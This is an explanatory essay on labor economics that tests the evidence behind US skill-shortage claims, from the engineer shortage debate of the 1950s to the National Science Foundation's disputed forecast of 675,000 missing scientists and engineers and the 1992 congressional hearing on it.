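# How Reliable Are Skill Shortage Claims as a Basis for Workforce Policy in the Age of AI?

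## What a skill shortage claim means and how it can be tested

A skill shortage exists when employers want more workers with a particular skill than are willing to work at the pay now on offer. Employers, government agencies and professional bodies in the United States have announced shortages since the early 1950s, first of engineers and scientists, later of programmers, and most recently of AI specialists and the electricians who wire data centres. Governments have often responded by issuing more work visas and funding more degree places and training courses. People who enter an occupation because of such an announcement bear much of the risk that it is wrong.

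Public debate tends to leave pay out of the definition of a shortage. Suppose that at a salary of $80,000 employers want 12,000 technicians and only 10,000 people want the work, a shortage of 2,000. If the salary rises to $90,000, some people in other jobs apply, some employers decide they can manage with fewer technicians, and the two numbers may meet at 11,000, ending the shortage without any new training programs. In *Occupational Labor Shortages*, a study of teachers, pharmacists, physical therapists and home care aides, Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) therefore call an occupation short of workers only if employers want more people than they can get at the current wage and the market is slow to close the gap. Most serious disagreement about shortages concerns the second condition.

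### Empty jobs, forecast gaps and missing skills

"There is a shortage of engineers" can mean that engineering jobs are vacant today, that a forecast shows fewer engineers in ten years than some estimated requirement, or that applicants lack abilities employers want. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and the numbers behind them come from quite different methods.

The usual way to measure unfilled jobs is to ask employers. In 1952, 1953 and 1954 the Engineers Joint Council, a federation of American engineering societies, asked firms and public agencies how many engineers they employed and how many they expected to hire in the next year. It wrote to 1,100 of them in 1952 and 2,000 in 1953. Almost 400 replied, and these employed about a fifth of the country's engineers. The economists David Blank and George Stigler, who had access to the replies, doubted in *Demand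 and Supply* (1957) that the sample was sound. A simpler problem is that an employer who expects to hire forty engineers has not said at what salary, and the definition of a shortage depends on the salary.

Counting job adverts avoids the need for anyone to answer a questionnaire, but an advert is a recruiting effort and one job can generate several. Barnow and colleagues put extra advertising, in more outlets and over a wider area, at the top of the list of things an employer does when a post proves hard to fill, since it costs little and commits the firm to nothing. So adverts can multiply while the number of empty jobs stays the same. In the 1950s the US Air Force had the right to review the salaries its contractors paid. Blank and Stigler found no sign that it used this power vigorously, but they pointed out that even a mild squeeze on salaries, with no squeeze on advertising, would go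 a long way to explain the newspaper pages full of adverts for engineers. Official statistics do not fill the hole. The US government's monthly survey of job openings reports by broad industry and has no breakdown by occupation, which Ron Hira, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* (2022), treats as the most important missing piece of evidence. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

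A forecast gap is projected requirements minus projected supply. To get requirements for engineers, the forecaster extends the past trend in each industry's ratio of engineers to all employees and multiplies by projected employment. The forecaster then extrapolates supply from the share of students who take engineering degrees. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, observed that requirements calculated this way tend to exceed supply. He described a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection from the early 1960s that implied a deficit of 267,000 engineers by 1970. Another, by the National Planning Association, a private research body, gave a deficit of 147,700 scientists and engineers if growth was to continue and 378,000 if the country was to meet its national goals. Folk could not say what such deficits signified. Nobody expected 267,000 vacancies, because a few would be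 enough to start employers bidding against one another, which would change both requirements and supply. The figure did mean that industry could not raise its ratio of engineers to other staff as fast as it might wish. A 1987 study inside the US National Science Foundation, which led to a famous forecast of 675,000 missing scientists and engineers, is also of this type.

Forecasts of this kind have also been wrong in both directions. In 1949 the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that there would be 450,000 engineers in 1960, but Blank and Stigler, using the 1950 census and a matching definition, counted 475,400 already at work in 1950. The bureau had badly underestimated how many people became engineers on the job, without an engineering degree. More recently, according to Hira, it overestimated job growth in computer and mathematical occupations by a factor of more than three for 2000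 to 2010, and underestimated it by a factor of more than two for 2010 to 2020. The bureau now warns that its projections assume that supply will equal demand, so they cannot be used to predict a shortage.

Many projections rest on a belief about how many skilled workers the nation ought to have. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959), quoted by Barnow and colleagues, argues that people who say the country has too few engineers to keep its technical lead are complaining of "a shortage of demand," meaning that they think someone should be hiring more engineers than anyone is now. That may be a good argument for a larger research budget, but it is a poor one for more engineering students, who would graduate into the same number of jobs. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) makes a similar point. It sorts shortage claims into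 five types, including claims that PhD output has fallen, that rival countries' share is growing, and that the nation needs more scientists and engineers. It argues that only unmet market demand corrects itself, because salaries rise and draw people in.

A skills gap means that workers lack abilities employers need, whether or not any jobs are vacant. The evidence for one is often test scores or the share of surveyed managers who are disappointed with applicants. But employers set the standard, partly according to who is available. Barnow and colleagues note that a firm may ask for a college degree when graduates are plentiful and find a high school diploma adequate when they are not. Test scores have a different weakness. Hal Salzman, in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Shortages?* (2013), calculated that only about 2 to 4 percent of US school students end up in technical work, so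 the average score of all students is weak evidence about the people employers will hire. If a skill is scarce, the scarcity should show up in what employers pay for it.

Interested parties have reasons to use the word "shortage" for all these situations. Barnow and colleagues point out that trade associations gain from claiming a shortage when they ask for more foreign workers, and that the employers they represent may find it convenient to deny one when negotiating with their staff.

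### What the common measures can show

Relative pay is the most informative single measure for most occupations. The wage test is whether pay in the occupation is rising faster than pay in comparable ones, because employers who cannot find people should be outbidding each other. Average pay can hide a rise, since an employer who hires many juniors lowers its average salary even while it raises every individual's. Folk (1966), in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*, preferred starting salaries because new graduates are mobile and few employers have a protected pool of them to draw on. Broad occupational categories can also hide a shortage. US statistics put all computer programmers together, so rising pay for those who know one language may not show in the average.

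An occupation's unemployment rate is most useful for testing a shortage claim when compared with the same occupation's rate in other years. In 2012 Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that a 3.4 percent unemployment rate in computer occupations proved a shortage, because full employment is about 4 percent. But 4 percent is a figure for the whole labor force, including people with little schooling in places with few jobs. Hira cites an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, that full employment in computer work means about 2 percent unemployment. By that benchmark, 3.4 percent was a sign of slack. Lawyers and accountants nearly always have unemployment below 4 percent, yet hardly anyone concludes that they are always in short supply.

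Vacancies come closest to what people mean by a shortage, but a healthy labor market always has some, as people retire, move and take time to choose. Barnow and colleagues warn that a vacancy rate that signals a shortage in one occupation may be ordinary in another. The normal time to fill a job also varies by occupation, and a post can stay open for months because the pay is low, the manager wants an unlikely combination of skills, or nobody is in a hurry. A long-open post is better evidence of a shortage if the firm has raised its offer and still hasn't filled it. Firms collect data on days unfilled, rejected offers and signing bonuses, but mostly keep them for their own use. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, which advises ministers on work visas, has tried to address the weakness of single measures by considering several together.

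Degree counts are the weakest of the common measures, though campaigners on both sides favor them. Salzman compared about 500,000 STEM graduates a year with some 180,000 openings. Hira compared 97,047 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2020 with the 56,900 new graduate-level computer jobs officially projected per year. Both comparisons make a general shortage look unlikely, but they don't settle the question. The second leaves out jobs that open when people retire or change careers, as Hira acknowledges, and neither can show why graduates work elsewhere. Salzman reports an analysis by Lindsay Lowell in which students who took a STEM path and then chose another occupation went into better-paid fields, so they were not a surplus that employers had turned away.

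The link between degrees and jobs has long been loose, so a count of diplomas misses both people who enter a profession without a degree in it and graduates who leave. Blank and Stigler (1957) estimated in the chapter *A General View of the Technological Professions* that the United States gained 333,000 engineers between 1940 and 1950, before subtracting deaths and retirements, and that only 57.7 percent of them were new engineering graduates. Most of the rest had learned on the job. About three-tenths of the people with engineering degrees in 1940 had left the profession.

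### Employers with power over pay

In the simplest economic account, a firm that cannot fill a job raises its offer. But some firms have a good reason not to, and their vacancies can last for decades.

Suppose a hospital employs 100 nurses at $30 an hour and must offer $30.30 to attract one more. It cannot easily pay the newcomer more than colleagues on the same ward, so everyone gets the extra 30 cents. The additional nurse costs $30.30 in wages plus $30 in raises for the other 100, or $60.30 an hour. If the nurse's work is worth $50 an hour to the hospital, raising pay loses money. The hospital would still hire several more nurses at $30, so it keeps the posts open, and its managers can truthfully tell a survey that they cannot fill them. Economists call an employer in this position a monopsonist. Barnow and colleagues cite a textbook's view that such a shortage is "more apparent than real,"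 because the hospital already employs as many nurses as it wants at the wage it has chosen, and that the situation is probably very rare.

How rare this is depends on how easily workers move between employers. The elasticity of labor supply to one employer measures this. It is the percentage by which the employer's workforce grows when it alone raises pay by one percent. In the hospital example it is 1. If workers moved freely it would be very large, and no employer could pay below the going rate for long. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010) estimates it from a change in how the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid nurses. Until 1991 the VA used a national pay scale that took little account of local conditions. Its starting wage in Milwaukee was $11.65 an hour, above the $11.20 that other hospitals paid, while in San Francisco it offered $14.00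 and other hospitals paid $16.30. A 1990 law told each VA hospital to match its local market, and about two-thirds of them had to raise pay immediately. Because Congress had caused the raises, the researchers could treat them almost as an experiment.

Other hospitals changed their own wages in response, especially those within 15 miles of a VA hospital, which firms in a perfectly competitive market would have no need to do. The number of nurses at each hospital barely responded to relative pay. The short-run elasticity averaged about 0.1, so a 10 percent raise brought in about 1 percent more nurses. If that elasticity were permanent, it would imply that nurses earn a tiny fraction of what they are worth to hospitals, but more people move when they have more time. An earlier study that Staiger and colleagues review put the elasticity at 1.26 over one year and 3.85 over three, and another,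 for California, found values from 29 to 56. The evidence on hospitals' long-run power over wages is therefore mixed, but it is enough to justify caution about the nurse shortages that Americans have reported almost continuously since the Second World War.

Pay rules, like wage-setting power, are a reason why flat pay does not always disprove a shortage. Folk described public schools in the 1950s that paid all teachers on one scale and so could not offer more for mathematics. Industry hired the mathematicians, and untrained teachers took many of the classes. Home care agencies depend on reimbursement from government health programs and cannot pay wages that those fees do not cover. Employers in such markets have real vacancies that do not show up in pay. Employers may also try other measures before raising pay. Barnow and colleagues list wider recruiting, overtime, lower entry requirements,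 shifting tasks to other staff, new equipment, training and better working conditions, roughly in the order a firm would prefer to use them. A shortage can therefore exist for some time before the wage test detects it. Still, anyone who claims a shortage in an occupation where pay is free to move but has been flat for years needs to explain why it has not risen.

### The dispute over engineers in the 1950s

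All of these issues came up in the first long argument over an American skill shortage. After the Korean War began in 1950, military orders and federal research money raised demand for engineers, and complaints of a shortage followed. Only a few years earlier, people had feared there were too many engineers.

Blank and Stigler defined a shortage as a situation in which the number of workers available grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries, and they expected it to show up as rising relative pay. They found a long decline instead. With the ratio of the median engineer's salary to average earnings set at 100 in 1929, it was 106.4 in 1939 and 67.6 in 1950. Physicians' pay had also pulled far ahead of engineers'. In census figures for 1939 to 1949, pay rose by between 57 and 65 percent in the three main branches of engineering, compared with 80.5 percent for chemists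 and 120 percent for pharmacists. The pattern changed after 1950, and the dispute was about how much.

| Rise in pay since 1950 (percent) | to 1953 | to 1954 | to 1955 | to 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting salaries, engineering graduates | 25.0 | 32.8 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| Starting salaries, graduates in all fields | 24.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| Research scientists and engineers with 9 to 11 years' experience | 21.1 | 24.0 | 37.9 | n/a |
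| Average earnings, manufacturing workers | 22.8 | 24.9 | 31.8 | n/a |

In Blank and Stigler's own numbers, new engineers gained almost nothing relative to other graduates and about 5 percent in five years relative to manufacturing workers, which is small beside the earlier loss of a third. Blank and Stigler called the change after 1950 "a minor cross-current in a tide" and reported no evidence of a substantial shortage, though they conceded that the market might have been tight in some places and at some times. The third row deserves more attention than they gave it. Experienced research staff had lagged behind manufacturing workers until 1954 and then got raises of about 11 percent in a single year.

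Blank and Stigler also considered the objection that employers might be holding salaries down. They argued that no firm could set the market's price, because the largest private employer of engineers had only about 2 percent of them and engineers were mobile. Of those who were in the profession in 1939 and stayed in civilian work in the United States, 30 percent had worked in more than one state by 1946. This was a reasonable answer to the theory of the time, which assumed a single dominant buyer. It is a less complete answer to later work on nurses, in which hospitals have power over pay, even though no one employer dominates, because workers find it hard to switch employers. Engineers were probably more mobile than nurses, but the 2 percent share does not by itself prove, as Blank and Stigler thought it did, that employers had no power over salaries.

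Arrow and Capron first objected that a trend beginning in 1929 was irrelevant. People had complained of a shortage only since the Korean War, so the study should have focused on the years after the war and explained the cross-current in that period. Later data supported them. In 1958 the economist W. Lee Hansen had examined two more years of salaries and concluded that a shortage existed and was growing. He also objected that Blank and Stigler had compared engineers with a workforce whose mix of education, occupation and sex had changed, which exaggerated the long decline in engineers' relative pay. Folk, writing ten years later with a much longer series, found that engineers' pay rose relative to that of all employees from 1953 into the 1960s, and he concluded that Blank and Stigler had "simply published too soon."

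That seems right about the direction, but rather generous to the people who had warned of a shortage. Folk could not find the same rise when he compared engineers with other professions. The pressure was in aeronautical and electrical engineering, while chemical, civil, mining and industrial engineers were in relatively ample supply. A policy of producing more engineers of all kinds would have been poorly targeted.

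### A shortage that lasts while pay rises

Arrow and Capron's more lasting contribution was to explain how a shortage can persist in a market that is working. Employers take time to notice a shortage and raise salaries because information spreads slowly, contracts take time to expire, and personnel departments revise pay scales once a year. If demand is still growing in the meantime, pay keeps rising but stays below the level that would end the shortage. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage.

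In one market the model needs four numbers. Let demand grow by *e* jobs a year. Let *a* be the number of jobs employers give up when pay rises by one unit, and *b* the number of extra workers who come forward, so that a unit rise in pay closes the gap by *a* + *b*. And let pay rise each year by *k* times the current shortage, where *k* measures how fast employers react. If *X* is the shortage, then:

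- yearly rise in pay = *kX*
- yearly change in the shortage = *e* − (*a* + *b*) × *kX*

The shortage grows from zero until the second line equals zero, which happens when *X* = *e* / [*k*(*a* + *b*)]. Pay then rises by *kX* = *e* / (*a* + *b*) a year, which does not depend on *k*.

In a hypothetical labor market, demand grows by 4,000 jobs a year, and each extra $1,000 of salary narrows the gap between demand and supply by 4,000 workers. Employers raise pay by $50 a year for every 1,000 vacancies. The shortage settles at 20,000 vacancies, because that many produce a raise of $1,000 a year, which removes the 4,000 vacancies that growth adds. Pay stays $5,000 below the salary that would clear the market for as long as demand grows at that rate. If employers reacted twice as fast, raising pay by $100 a year for every 1,000 vacancies, the shortage would settle at 10,000, but pay would still rise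 by $1,000 a year.

So economists can't judge the size of a dynamic shortage from how fast pay is growing. Two occupations can have identical raises while one has twice as many empty jobs as the other. The wage test also works badly early in a shortage. In the first version of the example, the shortage reaches about 3,600 after one year, when pay is rising at only $180 a year, and 12,600 after five years. An economist looking in the second year could easily dismiss the raises as noise.

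The model partly supports the sceptic, because it implies that pay rises during a dynamic shortage unless *k* is zero and employers do not react at all. An employer group that reports years of severe shortage alongside stagnant salaries therefore cannot rely on Arrow and Capron, and has to point to pay rules or wage-setting power instead.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, extended the reasoning to many linked occupations, such as engineering and physics, whose workers can do some of each other's work. Pay growth again settles at a rate that does not depend on how fast employers react, and pay normally rises in every linked market, even where demand has not grown. If a boom in electrical engineering raises physicists' salaries too, an economist who compares the two groups will see little difference in pay growth and may wrongly conclude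 that there is no boom. Comparing engineers with workers in general avoids this problem, but the result then also reflects everything else that affects graduates' pay.

Neither side in the 1950s could measure *k*, because there was no data series on vacancies for engineers. Arrow and Capron found it "remarkable how little direct evidence is available" on the shortage. Their model shows that a persistent shortage was possible, but it cannot show that there were 20,000 empty jobs, or any other number.

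In the same example, suppose a government training program adds 1,000 workers a year. The gap between growth in demand and growth in supply falls from 4,000 to 3,000 workers a year, the shortage settles at 15,000, and raises shrink to $750 a year. Employers and customers gain, but people already in the occupation get smaller raises than they otherwise would, which helps explain why employers and workers so often disagree about whether a shortage exists.

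### The training lag

Training also takes time, and demand may change before students graduate. Blank and Stigler observed that the number of engineers who graduate in any year depends on expectations from three or four years earlier. Suppose that in the example above demand stops growing when a student enrolls. Even without a training program, rising pay would shrink the shortage from 20,000 to about 9,000 by the time the student finished a four-year degree, or to about 2,000 if employers reacted twice as fast. Graduates attracted by the shortage would add to the supply of workers on top of that adjustment.

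Students who judge a career by today's salaries can therefore turn a shortage into a surplus. In a hypothetical field, 10,000 people graduate each year and start at $70,000. A burst of demand lifts starting pay to $80,000 for a year, and 2,000 more freshmen than usual choose the subject. Four years later, 12,000 people graduate. If demand has returned to normal and each extra 1,000 graduates lowers starting pay by $4,000, they start at $62,000. At that salary, 1,600 fewer freshmen than usual choose the subject, so four years later only 8,400 people graduate, starting pay rises to $76,400, and employers announce a new shortage. Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a supply and demand diagram, and first applied the idea to farm products.

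Whether a glut follows depends on what students expect. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* traces the idea from early versions, in which producers assume that today's price will last, to later ones, in which they learn from their mistakes or foresee the glut. In a paper for a workshop of the US National Academies, Sherwin Rosen and Jaewoo Ryoo modeled engineering with a four-year training period and students who respond to the pay they expect over a career. Students who look that far ahead will not rush into a field because of one good year.

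Neither theory fits the 1950s and 1960s well. Engineers' relative pay rose for a decade, but students did not move into engineering. Folk found that 10.4 percent of men entering college in 1964 chose engineering, a lower share than in earlier years. Fewer of those who started were finishing. Engineering degrees in 1951 equaled about 73 percent of freshman enrollment four years before, but by the 1960s the figure was about 52 percent. Mathematics took a growing share of degrees over the same years. Folk thought something other than pay must explain the pattern in engineering. Training lags are real, but whether they produce a cobweb should be checked in the enrollment figures, not assumed.

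Policy can make a lag worse. A student who guesses wrong about future pay bears some of the loss, but when a government expands a subject because of a wrong forecast, the loss falls on the people it recruits. Butz and colleagues warned that producing more scientists would be destabilizing unless there were more jobs for them at least ten years ahead. Ten years is a reasonable horizon for a PhD. For a twelve-week course the lag hardly matters, and the concern is whether the course teaches anything employers will pay for.

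### Three questions to ask of any claim

A skill shortage claim can be true and still be a bad reason to train people, so judging one requires answering three questions.

1. Was there a shortage when someone announced it? Relative pay is the first place to look, with unemployment and vacancies beside it, each against the occupation's own past. Where rules or dominant employers fix pay, vacancies have to carry more of the weight.
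2. Did the shortage outlast the time needed to train people? A two-year shortage of people who need four years of college is over before the first of them graduates. Visas, overtime or higher pay can act within that time, and a degree program cannot.
3. Did the training raise trainees' earnings? This is the hardest to answer, because people who sign up for a course and finish it are often people who would have found better work anyway. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, in which researchers assign applicants by lot to the program or to a control group and then compare what the two groups earn.

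## The forecast of 675,000 missing scientists and engineers

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans concluded that their country was training too few scientists. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act the next year, and federal money for science and engineering education rose steeply. According to the introduction to a 2004 RAND collection of papers, the United States had more newly trained scientists and engineers than jobs for them by the early 1970s.

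Demand fell after the first moon landing in 1969, when the government cut spending on space and defense and industry cut back too. The resulting surplus lasted until about 1975, according to The Scientist's *Science Shortages*. *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* (Marr, 2010) summarizes figures for the worst of the slump from a 1974 article by Robert Rivers, who edited a newsletter on engineering employment. Between 1970 and 1972 the country gained 150,000 engineering graduates and 25,000 immigrant engineers and lost 55,000 engineers to death or retirement, while the number with engineering jobs fell by 62,000. By these figures, some 180,000 people who might have worked as engineers had to do something else. Engineers who graduated in 1962 had benefited from the boom, but students who enrolled in 1967 graduated into the slump.

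Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer long at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, counts five such episodes since the Second World War. *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?* (Ivanchev, 2019) reviews *Falling Behind?* (2014), the book in which he describes the pattern. Leaders in government or industry raise an alarm, often an exaggerated one. Politicians respond with more research money, student places or visas, and demand booms. When the boom ends, large numbers of new graduates are still arriving, so careers stall and students avoid the field, which makes the next alarm more likely. The cycle takes ten to twenty years. It differs from the cobweb, in which students chase high pay, because the government creates much of the demand and later withdraws it.

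The 1960s fit this account very well. The account is weaker as a general rule, since five episodes of alarm cannot show how often alarms are justified. Teitelbaum, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *Is the U.S. losing the tech race?*, accepted that a few fields, such as petroleum engineering, seemed to have too few people at the time.

### How the foundation reached its number

The next famous forecast came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the research at American universities. *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony on behalf of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the forecast to 1984, when the White House science office asked the NSF to analyze the balance between supply and demand for scientists and engineers. A small policy division under Peter House did the work. *Congress Presses Probe Into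 NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) gives a different origin, though both accounts could be true. In that account, House started in 1985 at the request of the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, who was then trying to win a presidential commitment to double the agency's budget.

In April 1987 the division published *The Science and Engineering Pipeline* and sent it to more than 2,000 people. The paper projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in the natural sciences and engineering between 1985 and 2010. Later drafts ended the projection in 2006 and put the shortfall at 675,000, the figure that became famous.

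1. Project the number of college-age Americans. It had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. This was the safest step, because these people had already been born.
2. Multiply by the share of them who earn a degree in the natural sciences or engineering. The share had stayed between 4 and 5 percent for decades, and House assumed that it would not change.
3. Take the number of such degrees awarded in 1984 to 1986, a record, as the number the country needed each year.
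4. Subtract each year's projected degrees from that record and add up the differences.

Suppose a country has 4 million people of graduating age in its peak year and 5 percent of them, 200,000, take a technical degree. Later the age group shrinks to 3.2 million, and the same 5 percent take 160,000 degrees. House's method gives a shortfall of 40,000 for that year. The table adds the number of new graduates employers want to hire for technical work, which the method omits.

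| New graduates employers want | Degrees awarded | Shortfall by House's method | Position in the labor market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 too many |
| 160,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | balance |
| 180,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 too few |

The shortfall is the same in every row because the calculation doesn't include employers, but it does depend on the benchmark year. If the analyst had chosen a year with 170,000 degrees, the shortfall would have been 10,000.

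Adding up the years also made the figure sound larger than it was. American colleges awarded about 208,000 of these degrees in 1984, a record level. Spread over the twenty years from 1987 to 2006, 675,000 comes to about 34,000 a year, a drop of roughly a sixth from that level. The drafts put the running total at 540,000 by 2000, which implies an average gap of about 39,000 a year until then and about 22,000 a year afterwards. The total therefore kept growing while the yearly gap shrank.

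In 1984 Iris Rotberg, then at the National Institute of Education, a federal research agency, wrote that projections showed the overall supply of engineers matching demand for the rest of the decade. Rotberg found shortages only in a few specialties, such as electronics, computer design and petroleum engineering. An internal NSF briefing of October 1985 listed shortfalls of new PhDs in mathematics, computer science and some fields of engineering. The pipeline study's total could neither confirm nor refute these claims about particular fields.

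### Objections inside the agency

Some of the best criticism came from the NSF's own staff. It survives because a 1992 congressional hearing printed more than 1,300 pages of documents. Marr's *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* deciphers their smudged and handwritten passages. In a November 1985 draft, Myles Boylan, who was an analyst in House's division by 1991, noted that new graduates made up less than 8 percent of all working scientists and engineers. Boylan wrote that the number of bachelor's graduates in the natural sciences had for decades far exceeded the number who found jobs in their field, and that supply there would probably be adequate "even if the annual flow of new degree holders diminishes considerably." That is the first row of the table above, and it covered most of the forecast, since only 275,000 of the 675,000 missing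 degrees were in engineering.

Engineering was a harder case because engineering degrees matched vacancies more closely. A fall in graduates could have mattered if demand held up, but nobody knew whether it would. NSF forecasters expected jobs for aeronautical engineers to grow by 48 percent between 1988 and 2000, while the Labor Department expected 13 percent, possibly because they made different guesses about cuts in defense spending.

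Economists said that higher pay would close any gap, but House's division reported little correlation between starting salaries in these fields and the number of degrees. If that was right, pay could not draw in many more students, and only better schooling or recruitment would help. A reader at the NSF wrote a good objection on a memo House had sent in December 1988. School preparation might have been getting worse over the same years, in which case rising pay could have prevented a fall in degrees. The lack of correlation could therefore mean that pay had no effect, or that it had a large effect that something else canceled out. Even if the supply of students does not respond to pay, that makes a shortage more worrying if one develops but does not show that one will.

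In 1989 two staff members of the NSF's separate statistics division, Joel Barries and Mary Golladay, wrote critical reviews of House's projections. House rejected the reviews, and Robert Trumble, a business school dean, reviewed the work to settle the dispute. At a meeting of an outside advisory panel in January 1991, Edward Tufte of Yale, an expert on statistical graphics, objected that House had compared the slopes of two curves when one started from 200,000 degrees and the other from 800,000. House conceded that a common scale would flatten one of them, and Tufte replied that this was his point. The next month Golladay warned colleagues that it was dangerous to let one group make projections and also use them to argue for policy.

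### From fewer degrees to missing people

Bloch's early version of the claim was fairly careful. In March 1986, a year before the study came out, he told a Senate committee that even if students kept choosing science at the 1983 rate, the country would produce nearly 700,000 fewer bachelor's degrees in these fields over twenty years. The arithmetic was sound. But he had just described a society that would need a larger share of its people trained in science, so a listener could easily take the figure as a forecast of unfilled jobs.

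The American Association of Engineering Societies traced what happened next in an October 1990 bulletin. The table combines its findings with the other versions.

| Year | Who gave the figure | Figure | What was missing | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | NSF pipeline study | 692,000 | bachelor's degrees | 2010 |
| From 1988 | NSF working drafts | 540,000, then 675,000 | people with bachelor's degrees | 2000, then 2006 |
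| 1988 | Task force set up by Congress | up to 560,000 | science and engineering professionals | 2010 |
| 1989 | *Chronicle of Higher Education* | 560,000 | scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| 1989 | Women's College Coalition | about 750,000 | scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| 1990 | A newspaper in Frederick, Maryland | 750,000 | scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| 1990 | Congress, in an education law | 675,000 | scientists and engineers | 2000 |

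People who repeated the number treated a count of degrees as a count of working scientists, although many science graduates never take scientific jobs. Congress also moved the date forward, assigning to 2000 the total that the NSF's drafts gave for 2006. The drafts had projected only 540,000 by 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted 1.87 million people in scientific and engineering occupations in 1982, so anyone who took the law literally would have expected a gap of more than a third of that workforce within ten years.

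Prominent scientists gave the claim further authority. The Scientist (1990) reported a forecast by Richard Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that demand would exceed supply by almost 400,000 by 2000. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that shortages "are not inevitable" and that the labor market would adjust, though perhaps with costly shortages and surpluses along the way.

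### Budgets, education programs and visas

In a book written with his deputy, Roger Shull, House said that the shortfall argument had helped to justify President Reagan's proposal to double the NSF's budget over five years. Mervis's *Bloch Fleshes Out Long-term NSF Budget* reported that Bloch was asking for $3.2 billion by 1992. The agency's budget for science education grew even faster, and Mervis's *Getting More For Science Education* reported a rise from $55 million in 1985 to a proposed $251 million for 1991. Raymond Bye, the NSF's chief lobbyist, denied any scheme and told Mervis that the agency had never tied the number to a request for funds. Bye also did not think the agency had "ever cited a particular number" in testimony to Congress, but Bloch had done so in 1986. Allan Bromley, President Bush's science adviser, said that "a smart administrator uses whatever is at hand to make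 his case." He doubted the size of the shortage but was sure that the claim had helped the budget.

Congress' *Excellence in Mathematics, Science and Engineering Education Act of 1990* (1990) authorized graduate fellowships, undergraduate scholarships and programs for women and minority students, and set a national objective of substantially increasing the number of technical graduates. The forecast was one of the law's seven findings, alongside American students' poor test scores and the small numbers of women and minorities in science. The test scores and small numbers were good reasons for some of the programs whether or not a shortage was coming.

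The task force set up by Congress had relied on the forecast more heavily. Education Week (1990) reported that the task force wanted twice as many women, three times as many Black students and seven times as many Hispanic students to earn technical degrees every year of the 1990s. The case for fair access to science careers does not depend on a shortage. But anyone who recruited students by telling them employers would be short of 560,000 people was making a promise about jobs that the forecast could not support.

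The forecast's connection to visa policy is weaker. Congress also passed the Immigration Act of 1990, which created the H-1B visa, when publicity about the forecast was at its height. Harris Miller, who lobbied for the act on behalf of business, later said his side won because it had "refashioned the debate" from lost jobs to competitiveness. Talk of missing scientists can only have helped this argument, but Miller did not credit the NSF's number.

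### The 1992 hearing

Representative Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, opened an investigation in 1991 and held a hearing on April 8, 1992. His subcommittee wanted to know whether experts had reviewed the study before the NSF spread it and whether politics had shaped it.

Wells reported that NSF officials had approved the study in line with agency procedures. The NSF's head of public affairs had refused to issue it as an official report because the agency had almost never published a policy document of that kind, so the division released it under its own name with a disclaimer. The agency had told the subcommittee that nine named people had reviewed the study, seven of them from outside the NSF. The auditors contacted all nine. Eight said they had given no formal review, written or oral, and the ninth could not remember. Of the eight, four had received a copy and sent no comments, three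 might have had informal conversations about it, and one had discussed the model with House's staff. NSF officials explained that by "review" they meant "professional interaction."

The agency had also listed the participants in a 1986 workshop as reviewers, but the NSF analyst who organized the workshop said they had not discussed the study. It had claimed that an advisory panel of the Office of Technology Assessment had approved the division's work, but the office's project director denied this.

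Expert witnesses said the predicted shortage had never materialized and many fields had a surplus (West, 1992, *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*). (Education Week's website dates the article 1994, but the newspaper printed it on April 15, 1992, a week after the hearing.) Sherwood Boehlert, the senior Republican, compared Bloch's predictions to shouting "Fire" in a crowded theater. Walter Massey, who had succeeded Bloch, said others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility."

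House said in his defense that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never a forecast of actual supply and demand. He had told the advisory panel much the same in 1991, when he explained that his staff had refused to estimate demand, or to divide the total by field, because "the numbers were so weak." This is a fair description of what the calculation can support, but it is hard to reconcile with the title of his division's own drafts, which carried the number into print from 1989. They were called *Future Scarcities of Scientists and Engineers: Problems and Solutions*, and readers could hardly have guessed that the scarcities were hypothetical. House also conceded under questioning that he had boasted in his book of how widely people had accepted the study's assumptions.

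Bloch complained that the subcommittee had not invited him. He told the auditors that he and his deputy had been heavily involved in the study and that staff had presented it to the National Science Board, which oversees the agency. He had based his case for the study on demand. *Crisis in Science Students Seen* (Cohen, 1989) reports that he told a Harvard audience that year that the supply of well-trained students was lagging behind a growing national need for research. Arrow and Capron had called this complaint a shortage of demand, and House's staff had declined to estimate how many of the extra graduates anyone would hire.

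Forecasters who did try to model demand fared little better. Teitelbaum quotes the conclusion of a workshop that the National Research Council convened in 2000: "accurate forecasts have not been produced." The National Research Council blamed wrong assumptions, poor data and events that no model had included. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* on the supply of technical professionals records that the NSF came to rely on its own scientific divisions' advice about particular fields, rather than formal projections, for its graduate traineeships.

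### New PhDs in the 1990s

Advocates had pressed hardest for more PhDs. Atkinson warned that the country could be short as many as 150,000 of them between 1995 and 2010. He proposed 3,000 new four-year government fellowships and argued that waiting for employers to bid up pay would be slow and ineffective, according to The Scientist's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage of Scientists*.

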